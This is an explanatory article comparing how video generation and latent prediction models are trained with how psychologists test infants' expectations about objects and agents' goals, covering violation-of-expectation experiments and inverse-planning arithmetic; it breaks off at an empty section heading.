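# Do video generation models learn intuitive physics and models of agents' goals?

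## Which models are meant, and what would count as learning?

Video models are neural networks that learn from large collections of video to produce new video or fill in missing parts of it. Some of the researchers who build them think this training teaches a network more than what things look like. They argue that learning how objects move and what people are trying to do helps a network predict the next second of a film. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the video generator Sora, called scaling up such models a promising path towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world". In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) of Google DeepMind credited the company's Veo generators with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics".

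Intuitive physics is psychologists' term for everyday expectations about objects, such as that an object still exists when it is hidden and falls when it is unsupported. Goal attribution, the counterpart for people and animals, means treating an action as aimed at an outcome and using that outcome to predict what the agent will do next. Psychologists study both in infants, mainly by checking whether they look longer at an unexpected event than at a closely matched expected one. Researchers have since applied this idea to video models. They have gathered a large body of mixed evidence about objects and a small amount of recent evidence about goals.

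### How the models learn from video

A short clip might show a ball rolling across a floor, passing behind a screen and coming out on the other side. Three kinds of model could learn from this clip, each in a different way.

Most current video generation models, the ones that produce video from text, an image or earlier frames, work by diffusion. A separate network first compresses the clip into a smaller block of numbers, x₀. The training program then mixes in random noise, ε. In the variant that, according to *VIGOR* (2026), developers increasingly use, the mixture is a straight blend:

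x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

Here t runs from 0, the clean clip, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and usually a text description, and must output x₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clip. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the true direction. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself instead. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 0. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. *UniView* (2026) describes this procedure for Wan, a widely used generator.

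The network can denoise the frames in which the ball comes out from behind the screen more accurately if it uses the earlier frames, where the ball's colour and speed are visible. Training encourages the network to learn physics only because doing so reduces this kind of error. The objective has no separate term for balls or screens, and the error is an average over the entire clip, of which the ball is a small part.

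The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) distinguishes diffusion models from autoregressive models, which produce a video piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. It notes that recent systems combine the two.

A masked pixel predictor instead fills in missing parts of a video. In *VideoMAE*, Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) cut each clip into small cubes, 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, hid 90 to 95 per cent of them, and trained a network to rebuild the missing pixels from the rest. The error is the squared difference between the rebuilt pixels and the true ones. They hid the same patches in every frame, so that each hole forms a tube through time. Otherwise the network could fill a hole in an unchanging floor by copying the same patch from the previous frame, and it would learn little else. When they hid whole frames instead of tubes, the trained network's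 accuracy at recognising actions from their motion fell from 69.6 to 61.5 per cent. Tubes block copying only where little moves, though. If a tube covers the floor to the right of the screen, the network has to reconstruct the emerging ball from whatever the remaining patches show of its path.

Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, kept the hiding and gave up the pixels. Their model, V-JEPA, is a latent video predictor: it predicts a learned summary of the missing part. It has two components. An encoder, E, turns the visible part of the clip, x, into a list of numbers. A predictor, P, takes those numbers together with the position Δ of the hidden part, y, and guesses the numbers that an encoder would produce for y. Training minimises the gap between the guess and the target:

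‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. So the error is measured in the learned space. V-JEPA has to predict numbers that represent the region where the ball comes out, not the ball's pixels.

With this training setup, the predictor would always be right if the encoder gave the same numbers for every clip, but the model would be useless. To prevent this, the target comes from Ē, a second copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights. Training does not adjust Ē directly. Bardes and colleagues hypothesize that this works because the predictor stays close to optimal, which pushes the encoder to keep information, but they do not prove it.

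This design lets the model ignore detail that nobody could predict. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), who trained a larger successor, *V-JEPA 2*, on more than a million hours of video, give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Training penalizes a pixel predictor for every blade it gets wrong, whereas a latent predictor can leave out the grass and keep the path of a ball. It could in principle leave out the ball too, if the ball is small and rarely helps with prediction.

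The objectives also favor different predictions when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the ball might emerge on either side of the screen. A diffusion model can produce one outcome on one run and the other on the next. Squared pixel error is lowest, on average, for a blend of the two, with a faint ball on each side. For V-JEPA, Bardes and colleagues derive that the best guess is the median of the possible summaries, which is also a single answer with no measure of uncertainty. In Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, the computational neuroscientist Karl Friston says that such a measure is missing.

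Unlike all of these, a vision-language model takes images or video and answers in text. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, point out that the ones they tested learned to predict text, with video added afterwards, so no part of their training required them to predict video. If such a model correctly answers whether the ball could really have vanished, its answer may come more from text about balls than from video of them. Researchers use these models as a comparison and as automatic judges of what the generators produce. The distinction depends on how a model was trained rather than on its components, because Assran and colleagues later joined their video encoder to a language model, and the combination answers questions about video.

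### What people mean by "world model"

In the most basic sense, a world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, sometimes given an action. Definitions differ beyond that, and the survey *World Models* (2026) finds none that is universally accepted.

Developers tend to use the term "world model" broadly. Parker-Holder and Fruchter define world models as systems that simulate aspects of the world so that an agent can predict how its surroundings will change and what its own actions will do. Their Genie 3 fits this definition because users can navigate the scenes it generates. OpenAI stretched the related term "world simulator" to cover Sora, which turns a prompt into a finished clip that users can't act in. The newest Genie system is also called a world model, though Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists among its limitations that object permanence can drift as a simulation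 continues, and that interactions among several independent agents remain an open research challenge.

Critics want to narrow the term "world model". *OpenWorldLib* (2026) excludes text-to-video generation, arguing that a model that only receives a prompt neither perceives an environment nor interacts with one. *World Models* would separate predictive world models, which forecast the result of an action, from generative simulators, which produce realistic footage. Assran and colleagues already make a similar distinction. They call V-JEPA 2 a video model and mostly reserve "world model" for a version with a new predictor, which they trained on under 62 hours of robot video to forecast the results of a robot arm's movements.

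A third usage of "world model" matters most for the question of learning. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, reserve the term for a simple copy of the state of the world inside a network, which the network's output depends on. They remark that networks sold as world models do not necessarily contain one. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey sympathetic to the makers' view, describes a video generator as a world model plus a renderer. Even so, it concedes that in practice the world model's state is only implicit and the system is a single undivided mapping from input to video.

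### Three senses of "has learned"

The claim that a model "has learned physics" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

A generator receives the first frames, which show the ball rolling towards the screen, and produces the rest of the video. Its output is **correct** if the ball comes out on the far side at the right time, with its shape and colour intact.

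A model shows **correct preference** if, given two finished clips, one in which the ball comes out and one in which it never does, it rates the second as less likely. A diffusion model gives no probability directly, so *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) adds the same noise to both clips, has the model predict that noise, and treats the clip with the lower error as more likely. The error only bounds the likelihood, so this ranking is a working assumption. For V-JEPA, the test compares prediction errors in the learned space.

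One test of learning is whether the network internally tracks a ball while it is out of sight. Researchers train a probe, a simple function such as a small classifier, to read the ball's position from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, they change that activity to encode a ball further back and check whether the ball emerges later than it otherwise would. This second step is needed because the probe alone can't show whether the network uses the information or only contains it.

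Li and colleagues add the condition that the same simple probe must fail when applied to the raw input. If a plain ball moves at constant speed against a plain background, its visible position is a weighted sum of pixel values, and its hidden position is a weighted sum of its earlier positions. A linear probe could therefore find the hidden ball from the pixels of earlier frames, without a trained network. Finding the ball's position in the network's activity as well would not show that the network had learned to track it.

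A model can meet one criterion for learning and fail another. A generator may nearly always bring the ball out, yet have a lower error on the clip where the ball vanishes, because an empty floor is easier to denoise than a floor with a ball on it. Or it may rank the two clips correctly and still generate badly. It can rank them correctly just by having a higher error on the clip where the ball vanishes, but to generate well it has to get every frame right, and the ball may come out square or a second too late. A probe may locate the hidden ball in a model whose output is unaffected by it. Correct output doesn't show that a model tracks the ball internally, either. Li and colleagues mention a program that perfectly predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and it seems odd to say that this program has a model of the game.

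The same distinctions apply to goals. For example, a child in the scene might want the ball and walk around the screen to get it. The model's output is correct if the generated child heads for the ball wherever it now is. Its preference is correct if it has a lower error on a clip of the child walking to the ball than on a matched clip of the child walking to an empty corner. Internal tracking would require that researchers can read from the network which object the child wants, and that changing this information makes the child go somewhere else.

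### The rival explanation

Alternatively, a model might reproduce familiar appearances without tracking what determines the outcome. Balls that roll behind things usually come out again, so a network that has stored enough such clips can produce another one without representing an object that continues to exist while hidden.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple coloured shapes, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model they compared, trained on three million videos, had a velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. The measuring method alone accounts for 0.010. Outside that range the error rose to 0.427, and neither more data nor a bigger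 model reduced it.

How the models failed is more informative than the size of their errors. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model shown a slow ball might reverse its direction after the first few frames, as if copying the most similar training clip. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a red square might turn it into a ball. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation. They find that colour matters most in which case the model follows, then size, velocity and shape, whereas a model that had learned inertia would give priority to velocity and ignore colour.

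It is hard to say how far this carries over to commercial generators. The models had between 22 and 310 million parameters and were trained on videos of geometric shapes. In the same study, more training data did help when models had to combine familiar objects in new ways, cutting the share of physically implausible videos from 67 to 10 per cent. Researchers cannot simply repeat the main experiment on a model trained on much of the internet's video, because nobody can say which speeds and sizes lie outside the range of its training data.

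A test can keep the appearance familiar while changing the fact that decides the outcome. If there is a wall behind the screen, tall enough to show above it, the ball should not come out. A model that merely continues familiar footage will tend to show it coming out anyway. In the child's case, the ball lies on the left three times and is then moved to the right. A model that repeats the familiar movement will show the child going left, while one that follows the child's goal will show the child going right.

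## How do psychologists test what infants expect of objects?

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists infer it from what infants do. Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated research on early cognition for much of the twentieth century, studied how they search for hidden objects. When he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants under about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that they lacked object permanence, the belief that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight.

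But lifting a cloth to grasp a toy means combining two actions, which infants only begin to do at about nine months. A younger infant might know where the toy is and be unable to act on it. So in the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist T. G. R. Bower measured eye movements instead, for example whether infants looked ahead to the place where a hidden object would reappear. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reports that later researchers found confounds in this work or failed to replicate it. Even a reliable result would have been ambiguous, because an infant following a moving object may simply keep moving her eyes after it disappears.

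### How the method works

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) measured how long infants looked at an event, a response that requires almost no action. Psychologists now call this method violation of expectation.

Experimenters first habituate the infant by repeating one event until the infant looks at it much less, typically until total looking time over three consecutive trials falls to half that of the first three. Many studies use a fixed number of repetitions instead. The infant then sees two test events on alternate trials. The events match as closely as possible, except that one fits the expectation under study and the other violates it. An observer who can't see the events records when the infant is looking, and each trial ends once the infant has looked away for about two seconds. If the infant looks longer at the violation, this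 suggests that the infant expected something else.

Infants also look longer at anything new, however, and impossible events tend to be unfamiliar. Experimenters control for this by giving the impossible event a movement or final position that the infant already saw during habituation, while the possible event looks new. An infant who reacts only to novelty should then look longer at the possible event. Some studies instead make the two test events equally new.

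### The rotating screen

Baillargeon and colleagues tested 21 infants, aged from 4 months and 24 days to 5 months and 26 days. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen, hinged to the stage floor, lay flat towards the infant and could swing up and away like a drawbridge. During habituation, with nothing in its way, the screen swung through a full 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, then swung back. Twenty infants met the habituation criterion, after 7.35 trials on average.

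The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it touched the box, and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, and when it returned, the box was standing where it had been. The experimenters staged the impossible event with two identical stages and a one-way mirror. When the screen reached the box, they switched the lights so that the infant saw the second stage, which had no box. To adults, the switch looked like a brief flicker. The habituation event contained the same flicker so that it would not be new at the test.

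The two events can reveal object permanence because only an infant who believes the hidden box is still there has a reason to find the full 180-degree swing odd. Any other infant should find the 120-degree swing more interesting, because it is new and she has grown tired of the 180-degree swing. Infants looked longer at the impossible 180-degree swing in all three pairs of test trials, regardless of which event came first (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004).

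The infants might still have preferred the full 180-degree swing because it contains more movement. To check, Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 other infants of the same age with the box beside the screen, where it did not block the screen's path. These infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42). The control was imperfect, however, because infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials.

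In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants. She found the effect at four and a half months, but at three and a half months she found it only in infants who habituated quickly.

### Solidity, continuity and support

The rotating-screen experiment tests two expectations, that the box persists and that solid objects do not pass through each other. In *Origins of knowledge*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) looked for further expectations and their limits. They showed 4-month-olds an object that fell behind a screen, then removed the screen to reveal it on the floor of the stage. After the infants had habituated, the experimenters added a shelf above the floor and dropped the object again. This time it turned up either on the shelf, a new but possible position, or on the floor beneath, a familiar but impossible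 one. Infants looked longer when it was on the floor. In a similar experiment, infants of two and a half months looked longer when a rolling ball turned up beyond a barrier than in front of it. Control groups saw the same final displays after events that made both possible, so the experimenters could check whether infants simply preferred looking at one of them.

Spelke and colleagues treat these results as evidence that infants expect objects to follow a principle of continuity: a moving object traces one connected path, and no two objects occupy the same place at the same time. They found no comparable evidence for gravity or inertia. When the screen was removed, 4-month-olds looked no longer at a fallen object hanging in midair than at one lying on a surface. In later experiments, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (*Early knowledge of object motion*, 1994) found no sign that infants expected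 a hidden object to keep moving smoothly at 4 or 6 months. At 8 and 10 months this expectation seemed to be emerging, but it was weaker than the expectation of continuity.

Other experiments found that infants expect objects to need support at about the same age as they failed the test of gravity. Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon showed 4.5-month-olds a gloved hand that released a box either on a platform or in midair beside it, and the box stayed where it was. Margoni and colleagues report that infants looked longer when the box stayed in midair. When the hand kept hold of the box, infants looked about equally long at both events. The difference between the tasks may matter more than the two weeks between 4 and 4.5 months. Needham and Baillargeon's box stayed in full view, whereas Spelke's infants had to work out where an object had gone during a hidden fall. Infants seem to develop expectations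 about slopes later still. In a study described in a Macmillan textbook, 7-month-olds looked longer at a ball that moved up a slope than at one that moved down, but 5-month-olds did not.

These ages depend on which infants the researchers tested and how. An effect at two and a half months shows that infants have the expectation by then, but they may have developed it earlier.

### Is the knowledge built in?

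In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that humans are born with a few separate systems for representing particular kinds of things, and that people build later skills and beliefs on these systems. One system represents objects and how they act on each other mechanically, and another represents agents and their goals. On this view, the expectation that objects move continuously is part of the core object system and lasts throughout life, while expectations about inertia and gravity are added during development.

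Spelke, Katz and colleagues compared this hypothesis with the Piagetian idea that infants' actions reveal their conception of objects. The two make opposite predictions about whether infants first expect inertia or continuity. From about two months, infants' eyes follow moving objects along smooth paths, as if they expected inertia. But once infants begin to search for objects, they search in places an object could only have reached by passing through a barrier. If actions reveal knowledge, infants should therefore expect inertia before continuity. In the looking-time experiments, infants showed an expectation of continuity first.

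This is good evidence against one rival view and weak evidence against another, that infants learn continuity by watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* calls the general form of this view, that all knowledge is based in experience, empiricism. By two and a half months, an infant has spent much of ten weeks looking at objects. She never sees one solid thing pass through another, but she often sees things stay up with no visible support, such as lamps and birds. So an infant who learned only from what she saw could plausibly learn continuity before gravity. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, distinguishes asking which knowledge precedes any experience of objects from asking which knowledge stays constant as children grow. The looking-time results bear more directly on the second question.

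The two camps are also closer than their labels suggest. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) assume that core knowledge is innate but think it gives infants only a "shallow causal framework" for understanding events, so they still have a great deal to learn. A video model that acquired the expectation of continuity from video alone would show that the expectation can be learned, but not that infants learn it that way.

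### What else could make infants look longer?

Some psychologists doubt that these experiments measure expectations. Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that researchers were inferring too much thought from infants' looking. The two test events have to look different, and that difference may be what holds an infant's attention. In the rotating-screen study, the full swing contains more movement and lasts longer. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer argued in 1999 that infants prefer it for that reason.

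Familiarity is a less obvious explanation for longer looking. Infants who have fully habituated to an event prefer something new, but infants who are still processing it may prefer to see it again. If habituation ended too early for some infants, they would look longer at the 180-degree swing because they had seen it before. Researchers usually make the impossible event the familiar one so that novelty can't explain longer looking, but in this case familiarity would explain it. Cashon and Cohen argued for this kind of explanation, based on experiments with 8-month-olds.

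In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested these explanations against each other. They divided 36 infants into groups and habituated each group to a different event: a full swing with no block behind the screen, a 120-degree swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. Every infant then saw all three events, plus a 120-degree swing with no block. If impossibility drives looking, infants should look longer at the swing through the block, whichever event they were habituated to. If novelty and familiarity drive it, looking should depend on how each test event relates to the habituation event. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that the infants' looking depended on novelty and familiarity.

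Margoni and colleagues defend the method, which one of them, Baillargeon, co-invented. They acknowledge that their review is not neutral, and they accept that perceptual preferences can drive looking, so every experiment has to test for them. They mainly argue that violation of expectation doesn't depend on habituation. The infants in Needham and Baillargeon's study saw only test trials, so they had no habituation event to prefer or tire of.

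They also cite experiments that keep the test events the same but give some infants information that could explain them. In one, 5.5-month-olds watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. Infants looked longer when a tall rabbit failed to appear in the window than when a short rabbit failed to appear. Other infants first saw two identical rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and then looked equally long at both events. These infants had probably inferred that one rabbit stopped behind the screen and another came out. A preference for movement would not easily explain this result.

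The dispute has not ended. Paulus (2022) argued that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should leave it behind, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it as an important tool. The largest body of evidence comes from Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, who pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Every study had a last habituation trial, an expected test event and an unexpected one, so Kunin and colleagues could measure two effects in the same infants:

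- **Visual novelty:** infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the expected test event than at the last habituation trial.
- **Unexpectedness:** they looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, or about 1.25 times as long.

Different factors predicted infants' responses to visual novelty and to unexpected events, which suggests that longer looking at impossible events is not just another response to novelty. Infants who habituated faster responded more strongly to visual novelty but not to unexpected events. Older infants responded less strongly to unexpected events, but age made no significant difference to the novelty effect. The response to unexpected events also did not depend on whether the expected event was more novel than the unexpected one or equally novel.

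These results make it unlikely that novelty explains the whole literature. But the effect is modest, and one of two tests for publication bias suggested that small or negative results were missing. Correcting for this reduced the standardized effect from 0.29 to between 0.17 and 0.23, still above zero. An average over many studies also cannot rule out a confound in any particular experiment, and the 76 studies do not include the original rotating-screen experiment.

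### Surprise in the adult brain

Several mental processes could make an infant look longer at an event. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these processes apart by scanning adults' brains while they watched videos like those shown to infants. In some videos, solid objects passed through each other or objects vanished. In others, an agent suddenly changed its goal or took a needlessly long route. After an exploratory experiment with 17 adults, the researchers preregistered their predictions and tested 32 more.

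They reasoned that if unexpected events were merely new sights, early visual areas should respond to them more strongly than to expected events. If the events drew attention generally, the response should appear in regions that become more active whenever a task gets harder. If the events violated expectations about physics in particular, it should appear in the supramarginal gyrus, a region that is more active when people predict how objects will move than when they follow a social interaction. They used separate tasks to locate each region in each participant's brain.

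The early visual areas responded equally to expected and unexpected events. The attention regions responded more to unexpected events of both kinds. The left supramarginal gyrus responded more to unexpected events only when they were physical, not when they involved agents. These findings held when Liu and colleagues adjusted for brightness, contrast, motion and other visual features of the videos. So in adults, surprise at an impossible event seems to combine a prediction error specific to physics with a general increase in attention.

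The findings have some weak points. The response faded quickly, and the main analysis covers only the first two of four runs, as the researchers had planned. They also found an error in how they had chosen the attention regions, so they replaced some of them and reported both sets. The biggest weak point is that the participants were adults. Liu and colleagues predict that infants' brains would respond similarly to physical violations, but they have not tested this. Locating the regions takes long scans and tasks that infants cannot follow.

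### What a positive result licenses

If the controls are sound and infants look longer at the impossible event, experimenters can conclude that infants are sensitive to the one difference between the two events, in the direction the expectation predicts. The result does not show that infants have a general theory of how objects behave. For example, the 4-month-olds in the 1992 experiments noticed when an object had apparently fallen through a shelf, but not when one had stopped in midair.

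Infants may expect something in one situation but not in a very similar one. Baillargeon reports that infants of two and a half months expect a toy that passes behind two separate screens to appear in the gap between them. If a narrow strip joins the screens at the top or bottom, they no longer expect this, although the gap is still there. They seem to treat the joined screens as one object and expect anything behind it to be hidden. At about three months, they begin to take account of a gap in the screen's lower edge. An experiment that used only separate screens would make the younger infants seem to understand when objects will be hidden much better than they do.

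Longer looking also doesn't show that a child can use what she knows. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) turned the falling-object experiment into a search task for 2-year-olds. The children saw a ball drop behind a screen and land on the floor of the stage three times. The experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another underneath, and dropped the ball again. Only 12 of 30 children looked in the upper cup, where the ball had to be. When other children guessed without seeing anything fall, 25 of 30 chose that cup, probably because it was easier to reach. Children who had seen the ball land on the shelf from the start mostly searched there. The 2-year-olds seem to have searched where they had last seen the ball land, much as some video models repeat the most familiar continuation. At two and a half years, 14 of 15 children chose correctly.

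Four-month-old infants therefore pass one version of a test that 2-year-olds fail in another version. The infants only had to react to an outcome in front of them, whereas the 2-year-olds had to predict the outcome and act on their prediction.

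## How do psychologists test whether infants attribute goals?

Unlike a ball's motion, a person's movements depend partly on what she wants, which nobody can see. To test whether infants take this into account, psychologists again mostly measure looking times. But someone who wants the same thing twice usually makes the same movement twice, so an infant who remembers only the movement would respond just like one who has worked out the goal. Experimenters therefore change the scene between habituation and test, so that achieving the same goal requires a different movement.

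### A hand and two toys

Amanda Woodward published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1998. Infants watched a person reach onto a small stage and grasp one of two toys, always the same one. Once the infants had lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The person then reached either along a new path to the same toy or along the old path to the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the person grasped the other toy, even though the path was familiar. They seem to have remembered which toy the person reached for rather than the path of the reach.

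The arm might have drawn the infants' attention to one toy, as any object moving up to it would. So Woodward showed other 9-month-olds a rod, about as big as an arm, that touched the toy. These infants did not look longer when the rod went to the other toy. A grasping hand also covers part of the toy, and Woodward ran a separate experiment to check that this did not explain the effect. She then repeated the main experiment with 6-month-olds, who showed the same pattern for a human hand, but not for an inanimate object with finger-like parts that moved to grasp the toy. The effect was weaker at 5 months. In later work with the same procedure, 3-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up without help, looked equally long at both events.

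Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, accepts that infants connect the hand with the toy more than with the toy's location. But he objects that they could do this without understanding that the person is reaching to get the toy. They might only notice that one outcome differs from another.

### A ball that no longer needs to jump

Csibra suggests that we can tell whether an action is a means to an end by asking whether we would still expect it if it served no purpose. If someone wants wine, we expect them to pull the cork from a full bottle but not from an empty one.

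In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) had based an experiment on this idea. They showed 12-month-olds a computer animation in which a ball approached another ball by jumping over an obstacle between them. Once the infants had habituated, the researchers removed the obstacle. In one test event the ball made the same jump as before, and in the other it went straight to the second ball. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was familiar and the straight path was new. The same team later found this in 9-month-olds.

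For the control, the researchers changed only the habituation event. The obstacle now stood behind the moving ball, which still jumped even though nothing was in its way. These infants saw the same jump, the same end point and the same two test events, yet they did not look longer at the jump. So the main result can't be due to infants finding jumps across an empty floor more fun to watch. It depended on whether the jump had been an efficient way to reach the other ball during habituation. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animated tests for neural networks, draws on both this experiment and Woodward's.

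The balls had no faces or hands, so infants do not need to see a person to attribute a goal. Infants attributed a goal to the ball but not to Woodward's rod, possibly because the ball's path fitted its surroundings, a sign of purpose that the rod did not give.

Csibra calls this way of interpreting events the teleological stance. An infant taking this stance relates an agent's behaviour to the agent's physical surroundings and to the end state the agent reaches. If the behaviour is an efficient way to reach that end state in those surroundings, the infant treats the end state as the goal. An infant who knows two of these three elements can infer the third.

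In one test, 12-month-olds saw a large ball follow a small one. The small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers, the large ball went round them, and both left the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still went round the barriers. In a second test, the small ball stopped, and infants looked longer if the large ball carried on past it. They had apparently inferred that the large ball was trying to catch the small one, though they had never seen it succeed.

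### Inverse planning

Psychologists also describe this kind of reasoning mathematically. An observer who knows how agents choose actions can work backwards from an action to the goal that would make it a sensible choice. This is inverse planning:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) · P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and P(action | goal) is the chance that an agent with that goal would act in this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate that chance, the observer needs a model of planning. A common choice is the softmax rule, which makes cheap actions likely and costly ones unlikely:

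P(a | goal) = exp(−β·C(a)) / Σ exp(−β·C(a′))

C(a) is the cost of reaching the goal by action a, and the sum is over all available actions. β sets how reliably the agent picks the lower-cost action. When β = 0, the agent chooses at random.

Suppose the direct path to the second ball costs 4 and the detour over the barrier costs 7, with β = 1. While the barrier stands, the direct path is not available, so an agent that wants to reach the other ball takes the detour with probability 1. Once the barrier is gone, the probability of the detour falls to

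e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.05

The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The detour now has a surprise of about 3.0 nats, and the direct path has a surprise of 0.05 nats.

An observer who has learned only that the ball always takes the detour makes the opposite prediction, that it will take the detour again. If she gives the detour a probability of 0.95, its surprisal is 0.05 nats and the direct path's is 3.0 nats. The two observers make the same predictions on every habituation trial, so only the test distinguishes them.

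The size of the surprise depends on β, which the experimenter has to assume. At β = 0.5, the detour has a probability of 0.18 and a surprise of 1.7 nats. But for any β above zero, the detour is more surprising than the direct path, by β times the difference in their costs. The formula also doesn't convert nats into seconds of looking, so it predicts which event infants should look at longer but not how much longer.

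The same arithmetic explains the control. Suppose an observer starts out undecided between two hypotheses: that the ball wants to reach the other ball, or that it jumps on half of its trips for no reason. Each jump over a barrier has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so after five jumps she is 97 per cent confident of the goal. If the barrier stands behind the ball, each jump has probability 0.05 under the first hypothesis and still 0.5 under the second, so her confidence in the goal falls to 9 per cent after one jump and practically zero after five. At the test, a jump and a straight path should then surprise her equally.

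### How much does the agent want it?

Adults judge what someone values from how much effort they put into different goals. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants do the same, in three experiments with a total of 80 infants.

In the first experiment, 24 infants watched an animated agent and two target characters. Whenever the agent set off towards a target, a barrier fell in its way. To reach one target, it jumped over a low barrier but turned back from a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped over the medium barrier but turned back from a tall one. In the test, the agent stood on level ground, equally far from both targets, and approached one of them. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it approached the target for which it had jumped only the low barrier, and for 21.8 seconds when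 it approached the other.

The model of planning behind this experiment defines the utility of an action as the reward of its outcome minus its cost:

U = R − C

Suppose the low, medium and tall barriers take an effort of 1, 2 and 3 to cross, and turning back has a utility of 0. If an agent accepts an effort of 1 for one target but refuses 2, it must value that target at between 1 and 2. If it accepts 2 for another target but refuses 3, it must value that one at between 2 and 3. The second target is therefore worth more to it, so it should choose that one when both take the same effort to reach. Infants could not have got this answer by counting, because the agent approached and gave up on each target equally often. It also made the same sounds of enthusiasm for both.

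But higher barriers also require longer and faster jumps, and infants might have linked those features with the preferred target without thinking about effort. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, keeping distance and speed the same. Another 24 infants again looked longer at the less valued choice (30.9 against 27.1 seconds). The agent still climbed higher for the target it valued more, so in the third experiment 32 infants saw it jump across gaps of different widths, always to the same height. To show that falling was dangerous, the experimenters first let a ball roll over the edge and shatter. These infants also looked longer at the less valued choice (23.1 against 17.5 seconds).

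No single visible feature of the movement explains all three results. Liu and colleagues also compared computer models, and only the one with abstract costs and rewards accounted for both these findings and earlier ones, including Woodward's. Infants might think of cost as the effort an agent feels or as the physical force it needs, and the experiments cannot separate the two. *Dangerous Ground* (2022), a follow-up, reports that one-year-olds are also sensitive to another kind of cost, the danger in an agent's plans.

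### Goals, preferences and beliefs

In these experiments, an observer might attribute goals, preferences or beliefs to an agent. A goal is the outcome the agent's current action is meant to achieve. A preference is a ranking of outcomes that lasts beyond that action and determines which option the agent picks when all take equal effort. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, whether or not it is.

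If a child walks around a screen to get a ball, the ball is her goal. Her walk doesn't show that she prefers the ball to a doll unless she could have chosen a doll. If somebody moves the ball while she isn't looking, she will walk to the wrong place, though her goal and preference haven't changed. In inverse planning, preferences are the rewards R. An agent chooses the action that looks best given its beliefs, so the observer has to calculate P(action | goal, belief), although including the belief makes no difference when it is true.

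Infants seem to need to see someone reject an alternative before they infer a preference. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* describes how infants who repeatedly see a hand grasp a lone object typically do not look longer when it later chooses a different one. In Woodward's experiment, the person passed over the second toy on every trial, so infants in such experiments may be tracking preferences. However, Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, conclude that infants can reason about an agent's goals without evidence of what it prefers.

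Infants can make sense of the barrier experiment without attributing preferences or beliefs to the agent, because there is only one target and everything relevant is in plain view. Csibra is therefore cautious about concluding that infants understand minds. He argues that an infant can connect an action to its outcome and surroundings without thinking of the agent as having desires or beliefs. To show that infants understand beliefs, an experimenter has to create a case in which the agent believes something false.

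### Helpers and hinderers

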